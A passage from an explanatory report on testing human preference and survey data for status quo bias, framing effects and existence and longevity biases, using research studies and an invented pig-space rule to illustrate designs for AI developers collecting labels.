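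The starting insurance policy significantly influenced people's choices in the first of four rounds, but the effect was no longer observable in later rounds. Participants did not learn whether they had fallen ill until all four rounds were over, so they can't have been reacting to the results of earlier choices. Doing the task once seems to have been enough to reduce the effect. This is encouraging for paired comparisons, where one labeller may judge hundreds of items, but less so for a consultation in which each person answers a question once. Practice may also help less with a moral question than with insurance, where people can work out which policy pays best on average.

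Krieger and Felder changed the label and the preselected button together, so we can't tell from their results which one mattered. To find out, a developer could preselect an answer at random, independently of which option the text describes as the law. The software should also record whether each respondent touched the control. If the preset matters only among people who never touched the control, its effect comes mostly from recording non-answers as answers, and the simplest solution is a form with nothing preselected.

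Preset answers are becoming a practical issue because developers now use language models to suggest labels for human annotators to review. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) has a design that other developers could copy. Five annotators labelled each of 400 quotes, 200 from each of two collections. Some worked without help. Others saw a list headed "Suggested tags:", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:", or a form on which the suggested labels were already highlighted. Comparing the two lists shows whether annotators label differently when they know the source, and comparing the first list with the highlighted form shows whether they do so when they can accept a suggestion without doing anything.

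When the suggestion comes from the current model, that model's behaviour becomes the status quo. Annotators who accept its suggestions too readily will make the next model resemble it. But agreement alone doesn't prove bias, since a good model will often suggest the label that annotators would have chosen anyway. The developer could replace some suggestions with a different plausible label, chosen at random. If annotators choose a label much more often when it is suggested than when the other label is, the developer can estimate k from the difference, as in the pig survey.

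### What people read into a label

Telling respondents "This is now the law" identifies the existing figure, but it also implies that farmers can comply with the rule, that a parliament approved it and that nothing disastrous has followed. A respondent who knows little about pigs may reasonably treat this as evidence for the rule, and she would then give the same answers as someone who unthinkingly favours whatever exists.

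The survey can give everyone some of this information, for example by telling all three groups that farmers in other countries already comply with both figures and that voters there seem equally content with them. The survey could also describe a status quo that carries no information, such as a figure that officials drew by lot for a trial period. If k fell from 0.52 to 0.20 when respondents read about the lottery, about 0.32 of the original 0.52 probably came from trust in the people who made the law. Some of the fall might also reflect weaker attachment to a rule known to be temporary.

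People may feel no loyalty to a status quo that a researcher has just invented. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that their experiments left out many of the forces that keep people attached to real arrangements, including habit, past commitments and pressure from colleagues. Xiao and colleagues likewise stress that they tested only the effect of describing an option as the status quo, since none of their participants had made the earlier choice themselves.

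Car insurance allows a rough comparison between an invented status quo and a real one. New Jersey drivers got a cheap policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid for the full right, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they gave it up for a lower price. In an experiment described by Kahneman and colleagues, 23% of the people who saw the New Jersey offer chose the full right, compared with 53% of those who saw the Pennsylvania offer (k ≈ 0.66). Among actual drivers, Xiao and colleagues report 20% and 75% (k ≈ 1.24). The two states differ in other ways, and real drivers could also keep the default by ignoring a letter. Still, the comparison suggests that a weak result with an invented status quo doesn't rule out a strong attachment to a real one.

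In the survey about an unnamed country, this could seriously mislead a developer. Bram's and Dirk's answers would still depend on the label, but Elena's wouldn't, because her loyalty is to her own country. Swapping the labels would therefore flag Bram and Dirk, who are not biased by Bostrom and Ord's definition, and miss Elena, who is.

A developer can sometimes use a real law to swap the labels without lying. The EU requires at least 0.65 square metres of space for a pig of up to 110 kilograms and 1.00 for a heavier one. A developer could therefore tell one group of Europeans that the law requires 0.65 for a pig weighing 109 kilograms, and another group that it requires 1.00 for a pig weighing 111. Each group would then say which of the two figures should be the minimum for its pig. A two-kilogram difference in weight can hardly justify an extra third of a square metre, so a large difference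 between the groups' answers would come mainly from the law, which in this case is one Elena actually lives under. The survey would still have to say that the barns were due for replacement, because otherwise Bram would give the same answers as Elena.

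## Changing the wording while the options stay the same

A label swap changes what respondents believe the law to be. Researchers can also keep every fact the same and change only the wording. Any resulting difference in the answers is called a framing effect.

The test isolates the effect of wording only if the two descriptions are equivalent, meaning that anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. "Two thirds of the pigs will have room to lie apart" and "one third of the pigs won't have room to lie apart" are equivalent. "The new minimum would let pigs lie apart" and "the new minimum would make pork more expensive" are not, even if both are true, because they give respondents different reasons. People who answer those two differently may just be responding sensibly to those reasons.

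McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) applied this rule when they pooled earlier experiments for *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They included a pair of scenarios only if the options were the same in every morally relevant respect, and left out experiments that changed the facts, such as the number of workers on the trolley track. Political scientists often use "framing" for both kinds of wording. For example, Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combined 138 political experiments on different types of framing. An average across types of framing is therefore a poor guide to the effect of equivalent wordings.

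### The disease problem

The best-known equivalent pair comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students imagined that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. The first would leave 400 people dead, while the second had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. Only 22% of them chose the first.

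Tversky and Kahneman explain this with a reference point, the outcome people treat as neutral when they count gains and losses. The word "saved" prompts people to compare the outcome with 600 deaths, so they see 200 survivors as a gain, while "die" prompts them to compare it with no deaths, so they see 400 deaths as a loss. Each additional life saved or lost matters a little less to people than the one before.

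Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gain or loss feels as large as the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 ÷ 3 = 8.2, so the sure programme is better. A certain 400 deaths counts as −20.0, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as −16.3, so the gamble is better. (The full theory also has people weigh probabilities unevenly, which this calculation ignores.)

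The two versions differ because people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Loss aversion isn't needed to explain the result, since doubling every loss would turn −20.0 and −16.3 into −40.0 and −32.7, and the gamble would still have the higher value.

The result isn't evidence of status quo bias either, because both programmes are new and nobody could choose to leave things alone. The wording changed only what students compared the programmes with. The two reference points do match the two meanings of "status quo" in the poisoned water case, since everyone being alive is the present state and 600 deaths is what will happen if nobody intervenes.

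### When the wording concerns the status quo

A reference point need not be the status quo. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If he measures from the present, the bet will either gain $140 or lose $10. If he measures from the start of the day, it will either wipe out his loss or increase it to $150. The bet is more tempting with the second reference point, which is a state that no longer exists.

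Wording can change which option seems like the status quo by suggesting that one of them is normal. Credit-card industry representatives once asked that any difference between cash and card prices be called a cash discount, not a card surcharge. If a shop charges $100 in cash and $103 by card, both names are accurate, but "discount" implies that the normal price is $103, while "surcharge" implies that it is $100. Customers are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount.

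The pig survey could vary its wording in several ways. All respondents would first read that the law requires 0.65 square metres per pig, so a pen of ten square metres may hold 15 pigs.

| First wording | Second wording | Equivalent? | What a difference could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law keep the minimum at 0.65 or change it to 1.00? | Should the law set the minimum at 0.65 or at 1.00? | Yes | A reminder of which option exists affects answers |
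| Should the law allow 15 pigs in this pen? | Should the law forbid 15 pigs in this pen? | Yes, with the answers reversed | Dislike of bans, a habit of saying yes, or attachment to the law |
| What would justify changing the minimum? | What would justify keeping the minimum? | No | A higher standard for one option |
| Should the minimum rise so that pigs can lie apart? | Should the minimum rise although pork would cost more? | No | People responded to different reasons |

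The first pair is the most direct test, but a negative result would be weak evidence against status quo bias. Respondents who have just read that the law requires 0.65 may treat that figure as the starting point whichever question follows, and the comparison measures only the additional effect of the words "keep" and "change".

The second pair is harder to interpret because forbidding 15 pigs would also be a change. Someone who dislikes bans would give the same answers as someone attached to the present law. A survey could separate the two by also describing a country that already forbids 15 pigs in such a pen, where disliking bans would be a reason to change the law. Asking a single question with "allow" and "forbid" as the two answers would keep people's tendency to say yes to everything from affecting the results.

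### A higher standard for change

Blanchar and colleagues studied the asymmetry behind the third pair. In their experiment on degree requirements, students demanded more justification for a new requirement than for an existing one. Another group read about a new degree programme with no existing requirement. On the nine-point scale, this group's average was only 0.2 points higher than the average for an existing requirement, but 0.8 points lower than the average for a change. This suggests that people demand extra justification for change, rather than less for the status quo. However, this group also read that other programmes already used each of the two figures, so both may have seemed established.

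In a second experiment, 111 students considered a city council election between two candidates. A random half read that one candidate was the incumbent, and the rest read that the other was. Students set a higher standard for switching to the challenger (6.05) than for sticking with the incumbent (4.98). They also chose five questions they wanted answered, out of a list of 12. On average, 2.88 were about the challenger and 2.12 about the incumbent. They showed no tendency to pick flattering questions about the incumbent or damaging ones about the challenger, so they seem to have been scrutinising the challenger rather than looking for support for a decision they had already made.

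In a third experiment, 130 students read that their city either allowed or prohibited billboards. They again set a higher standard for the alternative law (5.87) than for the existing one (4.74). They then saw a summary of evidence in eight categories. When three categories favoured each law and two were neutral, students thought the evidence justified keeping the existing law (5.95) more than changing it (4.95). When four favoured the existing law and two opposed it, the gap widened to 6.23 for keeping and 4.19 for changing. When four favoured the alternative, the averages for changing the law (5.28) and keeping it (4.89) did not differ significantly.

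Across seven samples with 535 participants, the pooled difference in standards was d = 0.69, which is fairly large. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. The samples were small, all the participants were American students, and Blanchar and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. The wording of the items probably didn't cause the difference. The second and third experiments used items about "switching" to one option and keeping or "sticking with" the other, while the first used the same words for both, and the gap was about one point each time.

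A higher standard isn't a preference, so neither definition of status quo bias covers it directly. It can also be sensible, because only a change would require the rebuilding that worries Bram, and an existing rule has a track record that a new one lacks.

The standard is harder to defend once a respondent has counted these things. Suppose she thinks a minimum of 1.00 would be better overall, even after allowing for the rebuilding, the shorter record and everything that might go wrong, but still says the case for it isn't strong enough. Then she is either counting the same risks twice or favouring the present rule because it exists. If she also rejected a lower minimum, Bostrom and Ord would put the burden of proof on her.

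Students thought that the mixed evidence about billboards justified whichever law the city already had. If one city had a ban and another allowed billboards, the same evidence would lead each to keep its law, perhaps forever. Both could be right if switching were expensive enough, but otherwise at least one would be keeping its law only because it came first.

This asymmetry could enter a public consultation unnoticed. Participants who write criteria for good replies might ask an assistant to give strong evidence when it recommends a change, but not when it defends the present rule. A reward model trained on such criteria would score arguments for change lower than equally well-supported arguments for the present rule. To check for this, a developer could ask half the participants how much evidence a reply needs if it recommends 0.65, ask the other half about 1.00, and vary which figure is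 presented as the current law. Telling participants that the barns are due for replacement would remove Bram's reason for setting a higher standard.

### Changing only the question

In the route experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, all participants learned the same scoring rules, then compared routes by answering one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question was meant to make people count only the points scored along the route shown, and the third to make them judge how close the vehicle came to the best possible moves. A route that picks up a coin but heads away from the goal may do well on the second question and badly on the third.

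Nine people answered each question. Asking about immediate outcomes caused a small but significant shift towards counting points. Asking about decision-making moved answers in the intended direction, but not significantly.

A follow-up experiment added tunnels that carried the vehicle to a random place, and put each question to a group of ten people. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was supposed to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it scored. The only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage.

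The experiment shows that a developer can change preference data by changing the question, without changing what people value, and may not be able to predict how the data will change. Even "Which path do you prefer?", which the researchers chose to reduce their influence, leaves people to decide what to compare. The result isn't status quo bias, because neither route was the existing one. It isn't strictly a framing effect either. A route can have better immediate outcomes and reflect worse decisions, so someone could answer the questions differently without contradicting herself.

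### How well framing effects replicate

Framing experiments have generally produced similar results when other researchers repeated them, while priming experiments, including some famous ones, have failed badly. Knobe (2025) draws this contrast in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. In priming experiments, something incidental, such as sitting at a dirty desk, was supposed to change people's moral judgments. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also calls the framing effect reliable and says that hundreds of papers have reported it.

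The effect is usually smaller than it first appeared, though. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, cites a 2014 project in which 36 teams repeated the disease problem and found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, and found an average d of 0.50 when separate groups saw the two wordings. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and correcting for this bias reduced d to 0.22. If opinion is evenly divided, a d of 0.50 is roughly a 60% to 40% split between the two wordings, and 0.22 is roughly 54% to 46%.

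Gaines also gave a pandemic version to 1,000 Americans in 2020 and found a gap of only about five percentage points, which was not significant. Most other experiments from that year did find the effect, so the pandemic alone can't explain the result. One possible reason for the small gap is that the wording of Gaines's "saved" version, "200 of those 600 people", makes it easier to see that the other 400 will die.

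The original wording leaves readers to work that out, and some may not assume it. They may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The two wordings would then not be equivalent, because the first programme really would be better in the "saved" version.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults. With the usual incomplete descriptions, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the "saved" version and 47.5% in the "die" version. When every option gave both the number of people who would live and the number who would not, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Full descriptions thus cut the effect by more than half, from about 24 percentage points to about 10, whereas earlier and mostly much smaller studies had suggested that they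 remove it. A survey about pigs should therefore give both sides of each option, for example by stating how many pigs a pen would hold and how many fewer that is than now.

Hiring experts may not reduce framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even a high level of academic expertise in philosophy did not appear to reduce them in the scenarios they tested. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found the reversal among university staff and doctors.

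In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) thinks that framing effects reveal judgments that are stable but inconsistent. In the disease problem, he feels that the sure programme is right in the first version, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the right answer can't differ between them. All three intuitions persist even when he considers them together. He adds that framing effects appear in many different cultures. If this is right, a developer can't remove the effect by recruiting more people or asking them again later, and won't see the inconsistency if the question is asked with only one wording.

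### Which wording to believe

Sometimes it is clear which answers are mistaken. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. In one, most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. This combination was chosen by 73% of the students, and the opposite one by only 3%. But the popular combination amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular one offers the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750. When another 86 students saw these totals, all of them chose the combination that had been unpopular.

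Nothing comparable settles the disease problem, because neither preferring the sure result nor preferring the gamble is a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman concede that "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned". McDonald and colleagues make the same point about moral judgments. If two equivalent wordings lead to conflicting judgments, at least one judgment must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

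Averaging the two sets of answers would assume that the truth lies halfway between them, and balanced wording did not produce that average in either experiment. Gaines had a third group read about both the deaths and the lives saved, and a larger share chose the sure option than in either of the other groups. In DeKay's experiment, full descriptions hardly changed the answers in the "saved" version and moved the answers in the "die" version much closer to the "saved" ones.

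The pig survey would have the same problem. Suppose 70% choose 0.65 when asked whether to keep or change the minimum, and 60% choose it when asked where to set the minimum. If the words "keep" and "change" reminded people like Bram of the cost of rebuilding barns, the 70% is closer to what respondents value. If the words instead provoked people like Elena to defend their country, the 60% is closer.

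## Comparing judgments of existing and hypothetical practices

Many value questions ask people to judge a single practice, such as whether it is acceptable to give a 100-kilogram pig only 0.65 square metres of space. To test these judgments for status quo bias, researchers write two descriptions of the practice and randomly assign each respondent to one of them. One may say that the practice exists and the other that somebody has proposed it. Other versions call the practice common or rare, or old or new. All respondents rate the practice on the same scale, and the researchers compare the average ratings. A label swap instead gives respondents two options to compare and changes which one carries the label.

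A higher rating for the existing or common version suggests existence bias, the tendency to treat existence itself as a merit. A higher rating for the older version suggests longevity bias, the tendency to treat age as a merit.

### Existing, common and old

*The Existence Bias* (Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall, 2009) reports five studies. In the first two, people judged an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative. In the third, people who imagined a future event thought it more likely, and the more likely they thought it, the more they favoured it. In the fourth, people found a visual form more attractive when they read that it was more common, and the fifth extended the effect to taste. Loss aversion and transition costs can't explain the fourth result, because nobody loses anything when a shape turns out to be rare.

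The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes five more studies by the same researchers, who varied how long things had existed and tried to rule out alternative explanations one by one. In the first, participants rated two possible degree requirements, and rated the existing one more highly the longer they believed it had been in place. They might have feared losing something in a change, so the second study offered no choice. Participants read descriptions of acupuncture that differed only in how long people had used it, and those who read that it had been used for longer rated it more highly. But a treatment might last because it works, so the next two studies asked about the beauty of a painting and of an oak tree. People preferred both when they believed them to be older.

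Participants might still have assumed that a painting survives because other people admire it. In the last study, participants all tasted the same chocolate and read that the brand had been on sale for either 3 or 73 years. Those who read 73 years rated the chocolate higher. When asked for their reasons, participants mostly named taste, texture, sweetness and smell, and nobody mentioned the brand's age or other people's opinions. This is a problem for the follow-up question in the reversal test, because a respondent can give an honest and relevant reason without knowing that something else influenced her answer.

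More recently, Andersson, Timmons and colleagues (2025) tested judgments of a transport policy in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*. They described a town with a one-way main street, cycle lanes, wide pavements and a car-free square. In their first experiment, about half of the 800 participants read that the town already had this layout, and the rest read that it was a proposal. Participants rated only the layout itself, from 1 to 7, so the trouble of building it should not have affected their answers. The existing layout averaged 5.47 and the planned one 4.68. Fewer than 10% rated the existing layout below the midpoint, compared with almost 25% for the planned one. Pooling three of their four experiments gave a d of 0.49, which was larger than the effect of being a driver or a cyclist.

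The two descriptions were not quite equivalent, though. The planned version said that car parking spaces outside shops would become bike parking, while the existing version described the bike parking but did not mention losing any car spaces. Only one group read about this drawback, which may explain part of the gap.

### Torture and vaccine passports

People have stronger moral views about torture than about chocolate or cycle lanes. In an experiment that Crandall and colleagues published in 2009, some participants read that American soldiers had used torture for a long time, and others read that it was new to the War on Terror. The first group viewed torture more favourably, according to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a researcher's blog post.

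Participants who read that torture had a long history also thought it more effective. They may have reasoned that an army would not keep using a method that failed. The blog post reports a later experiment in which some participants read that torture had helped to locate Osama bin Laden and others read that it had not. Those who read that it had helped were more favourable towards torture. Believing that torture works can thus raise support for it without any mention of a long history, and the 2009 experiment doesn't show how much of the effect it found came from such a belief.

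*COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* (Sotis, Allena et al., 2021) tested whether telling people about a precedent would increase their support for a new policy. In May 2021, 4,000 Americans read a description of a pass that would let people show their vaccination status when travelling abroad. A quarter of the sample read only this description. Another quarter also read that such requirements were not new, and saw a picture of the yellow card that travellers already use to prove vaccination against yellow fever. Participants then rated their agreement with 13 statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

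The precedent significantly changed the answers to nine statements, by between 0.31 and 0.53 points after adjustment for differences between the groups. People who had seen the yellow card thought the pass more important and less of a threat to liberty and privacy, and agreed more that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. There was no significant effect on these four statements:

- It would be unfair to let pass holders travel to countries with less access to vaccines, where they might meet unvaccinated people.
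- The pass could easily be forged.
- The pass would induce more people to get vaccinated.
- The respondent would deliberately catch COVID-19 to obtain a pass.

The precedent didn't change people's own intention to get vaccinated either. Agreement with the last statement averaged only 0.58 without the precedent, so it could hardly have fallen. The statements about forgery and vaccination rates are predictions, and people can learn little about either from a picture of a yellow card. But participants who saw the card were also more inclined to predict that the pass would help prevent new variants, so attachment to precedent affects predictions as well as moral judgments. A developer who had asked just one of the 13 questions could have concluded that the bias was present or absent, depending on the question.

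A third group read that only one in three Americans opposed the pass. This raised the pass's perceived importance about as much as the precedent did, but didn't significantly change any of the ratings of unfairness. It is therefore hard to explain the precedent's effect on those ratings by saying that participants used it to guess what other Americans think. Participants could still have been making a sensible inference, since the yellow card shows that countries have required proof of vaccination before without obvious disaster. The COVID-19 pass was a new proposal in every version, so the experiment tested the effect of a precedent, not the effect of the policy already being in place.

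### Older than the respondent

Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, proposed that a technology counts as the status quo if it is older than the person judging it. They ran four studies with 2,454 American online workers. Wu (2025) describes the first study in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, a plan to repeat it. Participants read about aerogel, an extremely light material, in a text that dated its invention to either 15 years before or 15 years after their birth. They then rated its impact on society from −3 to 3. Those who believed aerogel was older than they were gave it higher ratings.

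In Nautilus' *Why are people biased against new technology?* (2022), Fisher explains that people assume a technology invented before their birth is part of how the world works. But the earlier invention date, 15 years before the participant's birth, also made aerogel 30 years older, so ordinary longevity bias would produce the same result. Adding a third date, 45 years before birth, would help separate the two explanations. Ratings should rise further between 15 and 45 years if longevity bias is responsible, but not if all that matters is whether the technology was invented before the participant was born.

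The other three studies, of real technologies, found that people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. Researchers can't assign people a date of birth, so these results leave more room for other explanations. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (Protzko and Schooler, 2023) found that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts young people. Someone who grew up with video games may think well of them because she has played them, whether or not she sees them as the status quo.

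If the pattern also holds for AI, it will affect preference data about chatbots. Every adult labeller today remembers a time before ChatGPT. People born since its release may judge the same behaviour more favourably when they grow up, so a developer who reuses old judgments should record when people gave them.

### People who welcome change

Existence and longevity biases may not be universal. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change tended to favour long-standing or common things. People who accept change rated things less favourably when they were long-standing or common. In a reanalysis of earlier American data, the people who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified more strongly as Republicans.

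Because of this, an average could hide a strong influence. Suppose half of a survey's respondents resist change, half welcome it, and all of them rate a rule on a seven-point scale.

| Respondents | Rule described as old | Rule described as new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist change | 5.0 | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| Welcome change | 3.4 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

A developer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the rule's age made no difference, although it changed each respondent's rating by 0.8 points. The average also depends on who takes part. If 70% of respondents welcomed change, the overall gap would be 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.32, and the survey would seem to show a bias in favour of new rules.

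A wider spread of answers for the old rule can be a warning sign. If the standard deviation within each half is 1.0, the standard deviation across all ratings is 1.0 for the new rule but about 1.3 for the old one, because the rule's age has made the two halves' average ratings differ. A more direct check is to measure respondents' resistance to change before they read about the rule, then calculate the gap separately for high and low scorers. This requires a larger survey, because the difference between the gaps in two equal halves has twice the sampling error of the overall gap.

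Other evidence only partly supports this. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences*, asked 112 American adults whether people should engage in typical and atypical behaviours. More conservative participants approved more of the typical behaviours and less of the atypical ones. This gap in approval grew by about 3.5 points out of 100 with each extra point on a nine-point conservatism scale. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, also found that people vary in how readily they confuse long existence with goodness, and that those who do so more readily tend to see social inequality as more legitimate.

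In the town layout experiment, however, resistance to change made no difference to the gap. Participants who scored higher on it gave lower ratings to both the planned and the existing layout. People with low resistance to change are also unlikely to prefer the planned layout. Even if resistance to change mattered as much as the 95% confidence interval allows, people two points below the average would still have preferred the existing layout by nearly 0.4 points. A bias confined to Republicans would not easily explain the vaccine passport result either, because they made up only 16.5% of that experiment's sample.

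The two kinds of experiment may measure different things. Calling acupuncture ancient appeals to people who like tradition, but some people are indifferent to tradition or even dislike it. Calling a street layout a plan makes people think about what could go wrong, which even people who enjoy change can do. Until somebody tests both on the same respondents, a developer should check whether any survey that varies the age of a practice has opposite effects on different respondents, and should not conclude from a small average effect that the answers are unbiased.

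### From "is" to "ought"

Tworek and Cimpian attribute the step from "this is common" to "this is right" to the way people explain things. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think first of the roses' beauty and sweet smell. According to Tworek and Cimpian, the real reason has more to do with businesses that needed a flower they could import in bulk in February, but such facts about history and circumstances come to mind less easily. People who explain the custom by the beauty of roses find it hard to imagine the custom being different, and can easily conclude that people ought to give roses. They would be more likely to see the custom as an accident if they explained it by what importers needed.

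They call the preference for explaining things by their own features an inherence bias, and tested its effects in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 adults read factual passages about six common habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and said whether it was good that so many people had them. Those who showed a stronger inherence bias on a separate set of questions tended to approve of the habits more (r = 0.30). The second study found this link for typical behaviours but not for atypical ones, so the link didn't just reflect a tendency to agree with everything. A replication with 168 people gave the same result for typical behaviours.

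Tworek and Cimpian also tested whether the explanations cause the approval. Out of another 267 adults, some first rated strongly worded historical explanations, for example that people give flowers because of florists' advertising. These adults then approved of the six common habits slightly less than a control group did (5.45 versus 5.78 on a nine-point scale). In the last study, 48 children aged four to seven heard either that brides wear white because it is bright or that they do so because an important queen once did. The children were less inclined to say that things should be this way after hearing the historical explanation.

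The evidence for a causal link is good, but the effect on adults was small (d = 0.27), and the historical explanations may also have made participants warier of their first thoughts in general. The habits were also mostly harmless, so it is uncertain how far the account applies to contested moral questions.

A developer could still borrow the method by giving two groups of respondents different explanations for the rule, both equally irrelevant to the pigs' welfare. Half could read that a country chose 0.65 square metres because it divided evenly into the standard barn of the time, and the other half that 0.65 is a neat, easily remembered number. A lower rating from the first group would fit Tworek and Cimpian's account. If the second group read instead that a pig of this weight takes up about that much room when it lies down, the test wouldn't isolate the bias, because that is a better reason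 for the rule and even unbiased respondents would rate the rule higher.

### Learning that you are already in the machine

Philosophers have applied a similar comparison to a thought experiment. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Most people say they would not plug in. Many philosophers conclude that people value contact with reality, not only how their lives feel from the inside.

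Felipe De Brigard suspected that people might be unwilling to leave the life they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the story. A stranger tells you that your whole life has taken place in an experience machine, by mistake, and offers to disconnect you. De Brigard gave three versions of this story to 72 students. In the version where they learned nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay connected. The share was 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87% when they were really in a maximum-security prison.

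About half the students stayed in the machine in the first two versions, even when they would have been rich outside it. If contact with reality were what mattered most to nearly everyone, a large majority should have left. Each version had only 24 students, so each figure could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, but the result still counts against the idea that nearly everyone who refuses the original machine does so for the sake of reality.

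The reversal doesn't show what people would choose if they had no attachment to either life. Attachment to the status quo is a reason to stay out of the machine in the original story and to stay in it in De Brigard's. Dan Weijers made this objection in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), arguing that reversed versions are also affected by status quo bias and by other irrelevant factors. Someone who stays connected may be thinking of a partner and children she would never see again, or may be afraid of a real life she knows nothing about.

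Weijers therefore wrote a version that favours neither side. A stranger has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and respondents say where he should spend the rest of his life. His past gives him no single status quo, and respondents have no family of their own at stake. Weijers concluded that the answers to this version give no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

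A developer could reverse the pig survey's question in the same way, by asking respondents to imagine learning that the law has always required 1.00 square metre. This is Nebel's test for status quo bias, applied to an imagined status quo. As with the machine, the reversed question could reveal an attachment to the existing rule, but the developer should not treat the new answers as unbiased.

### Innocent explanations for a gap

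The survival of a practice can be evidence that it works. Suppose that half of all new rules are good, and that 80% of good rules and 40% of bad ones last for 50 years. Of every 100 new rules, 40 good ones and 20 bad ones will survive, so someone who knows only that a rule is 50 years old should think it 67% likely to be good. Tworek and Cimpian mention this kind of argument when discussing the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. In his dissent, Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that marriage between men and women had existed "for millennia", which might mean that he took its long survival as evidence of its value. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests that the tendency to prefer established practices probably has some lasting adaptive value.

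How much a practice's survival counts in its favour depends on what would have ended it. Pigs had no say in the 0.65 rule, so its long use is good evidence that farmers can tolerate it but poor evidence that it gives pigs enough room. Slavery and child labour lasted a very long time because the people they harmed had little power to end them.

Hypothetical practices are also usually underdescribed. A respondent who reads 140 words about a town has to imagine the rest, and she may imagine it differently if the town is only a plan. Andersson and colleagues let participants choose which further questions they wanted answered. Of those who read about the plan, 70% wanted to know about the effects on local businesses, compared with 55% of those who read about the existing town. For community health, the figures were 19% and 29%. In the second experiment, participants expected less favorable answers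 to most of the questions if the layout was only planned. In the third, participants listed their thoughts about the layout, and 79% of those who read about the existing town listed only positive thoughts or began with them, compared with 56% for the plan.

Andersson and colleagues think the bias arises because people look first for the drawbacks of something they might get, and look less hard for those of something they already have. This may be a fault in their thinking, but it may also be a reasonable response to missing information, since planners have more reason to hide drawbacks than residents do. Researchers can find out which by giving all raters the answers to the obvious questions before they rate the practice. If the gap between ratings of existing and hypothetical practices disappears, it came from guesses about the missing facts.

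Respondents may not believe what they read. Wu warns that anyone can look up when aerogel was really invented, and Sotis and colleagues did not check whether participants had taken in the information about precedent. If 30% of respondents ignore a claim that would otherwise raise ratings by 0.8 points, the measured gap will be only 0.56 points. Excluding people who say afterwards that they did not believe the description can make matters worse. If one version is easier to believe than the other, the remaining groups will differ in how trusting they are. Testing the descriptions on a separate sample and rewriting the unconvincing ones is a better solution.

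Another influence affects comparisons between real old practices and real new ones. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* explains why people often rate new products and ideas above similar older ones. After a bad experience with something, people avoid it, so they never discover that they were just unlucky. People have had more time to form such mistaken judgments of older things. This could hide a real longevity bias. An experiment avoids this problem because everyone judges the same thing and only its stated age varies.

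### The pig-space rule in an invented country

The simplest version of the design doesn't suit the pig-space rule. If one group reads that a country requires 0.65 square metres per pig and another reads that its parliament is considering this requirement, the second group will wonder what the current law is. The proposal would help the pigs if the country has no minimum, but harm them if it already requires 1.00. The two groups would be judging different changes, so a difference between their ratings would be weak evidence of existence bias.

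Varying the age of the rule avoids this. A survey could describe an openly fictional country that had no minimum until it adopted one of 0.65 square metres. One group would be told this happened 3 years ago, and the other 60 years ago. Because the country is fictional, respondents can't look it up and researchers don't have to deceive them. Both groups would see the same scale drawing of a pen, read the same details about the floor, the straw and the price of pork, and rate how acceptable the rule is today from 1 to 7. The question should be about the rule, not the legislators, because respondents may excuse legislators of 60 years ago for knowing less about pigs.

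Half of each group would also read a track record, for example how many pigs inspectors found injured over the past two years and how many farms had closed. The figures would be identical for the old rule and the new one. The results might look like this:

| Information about results | Rule is 3 years old | Rule is 60 years old | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Same two-year record | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

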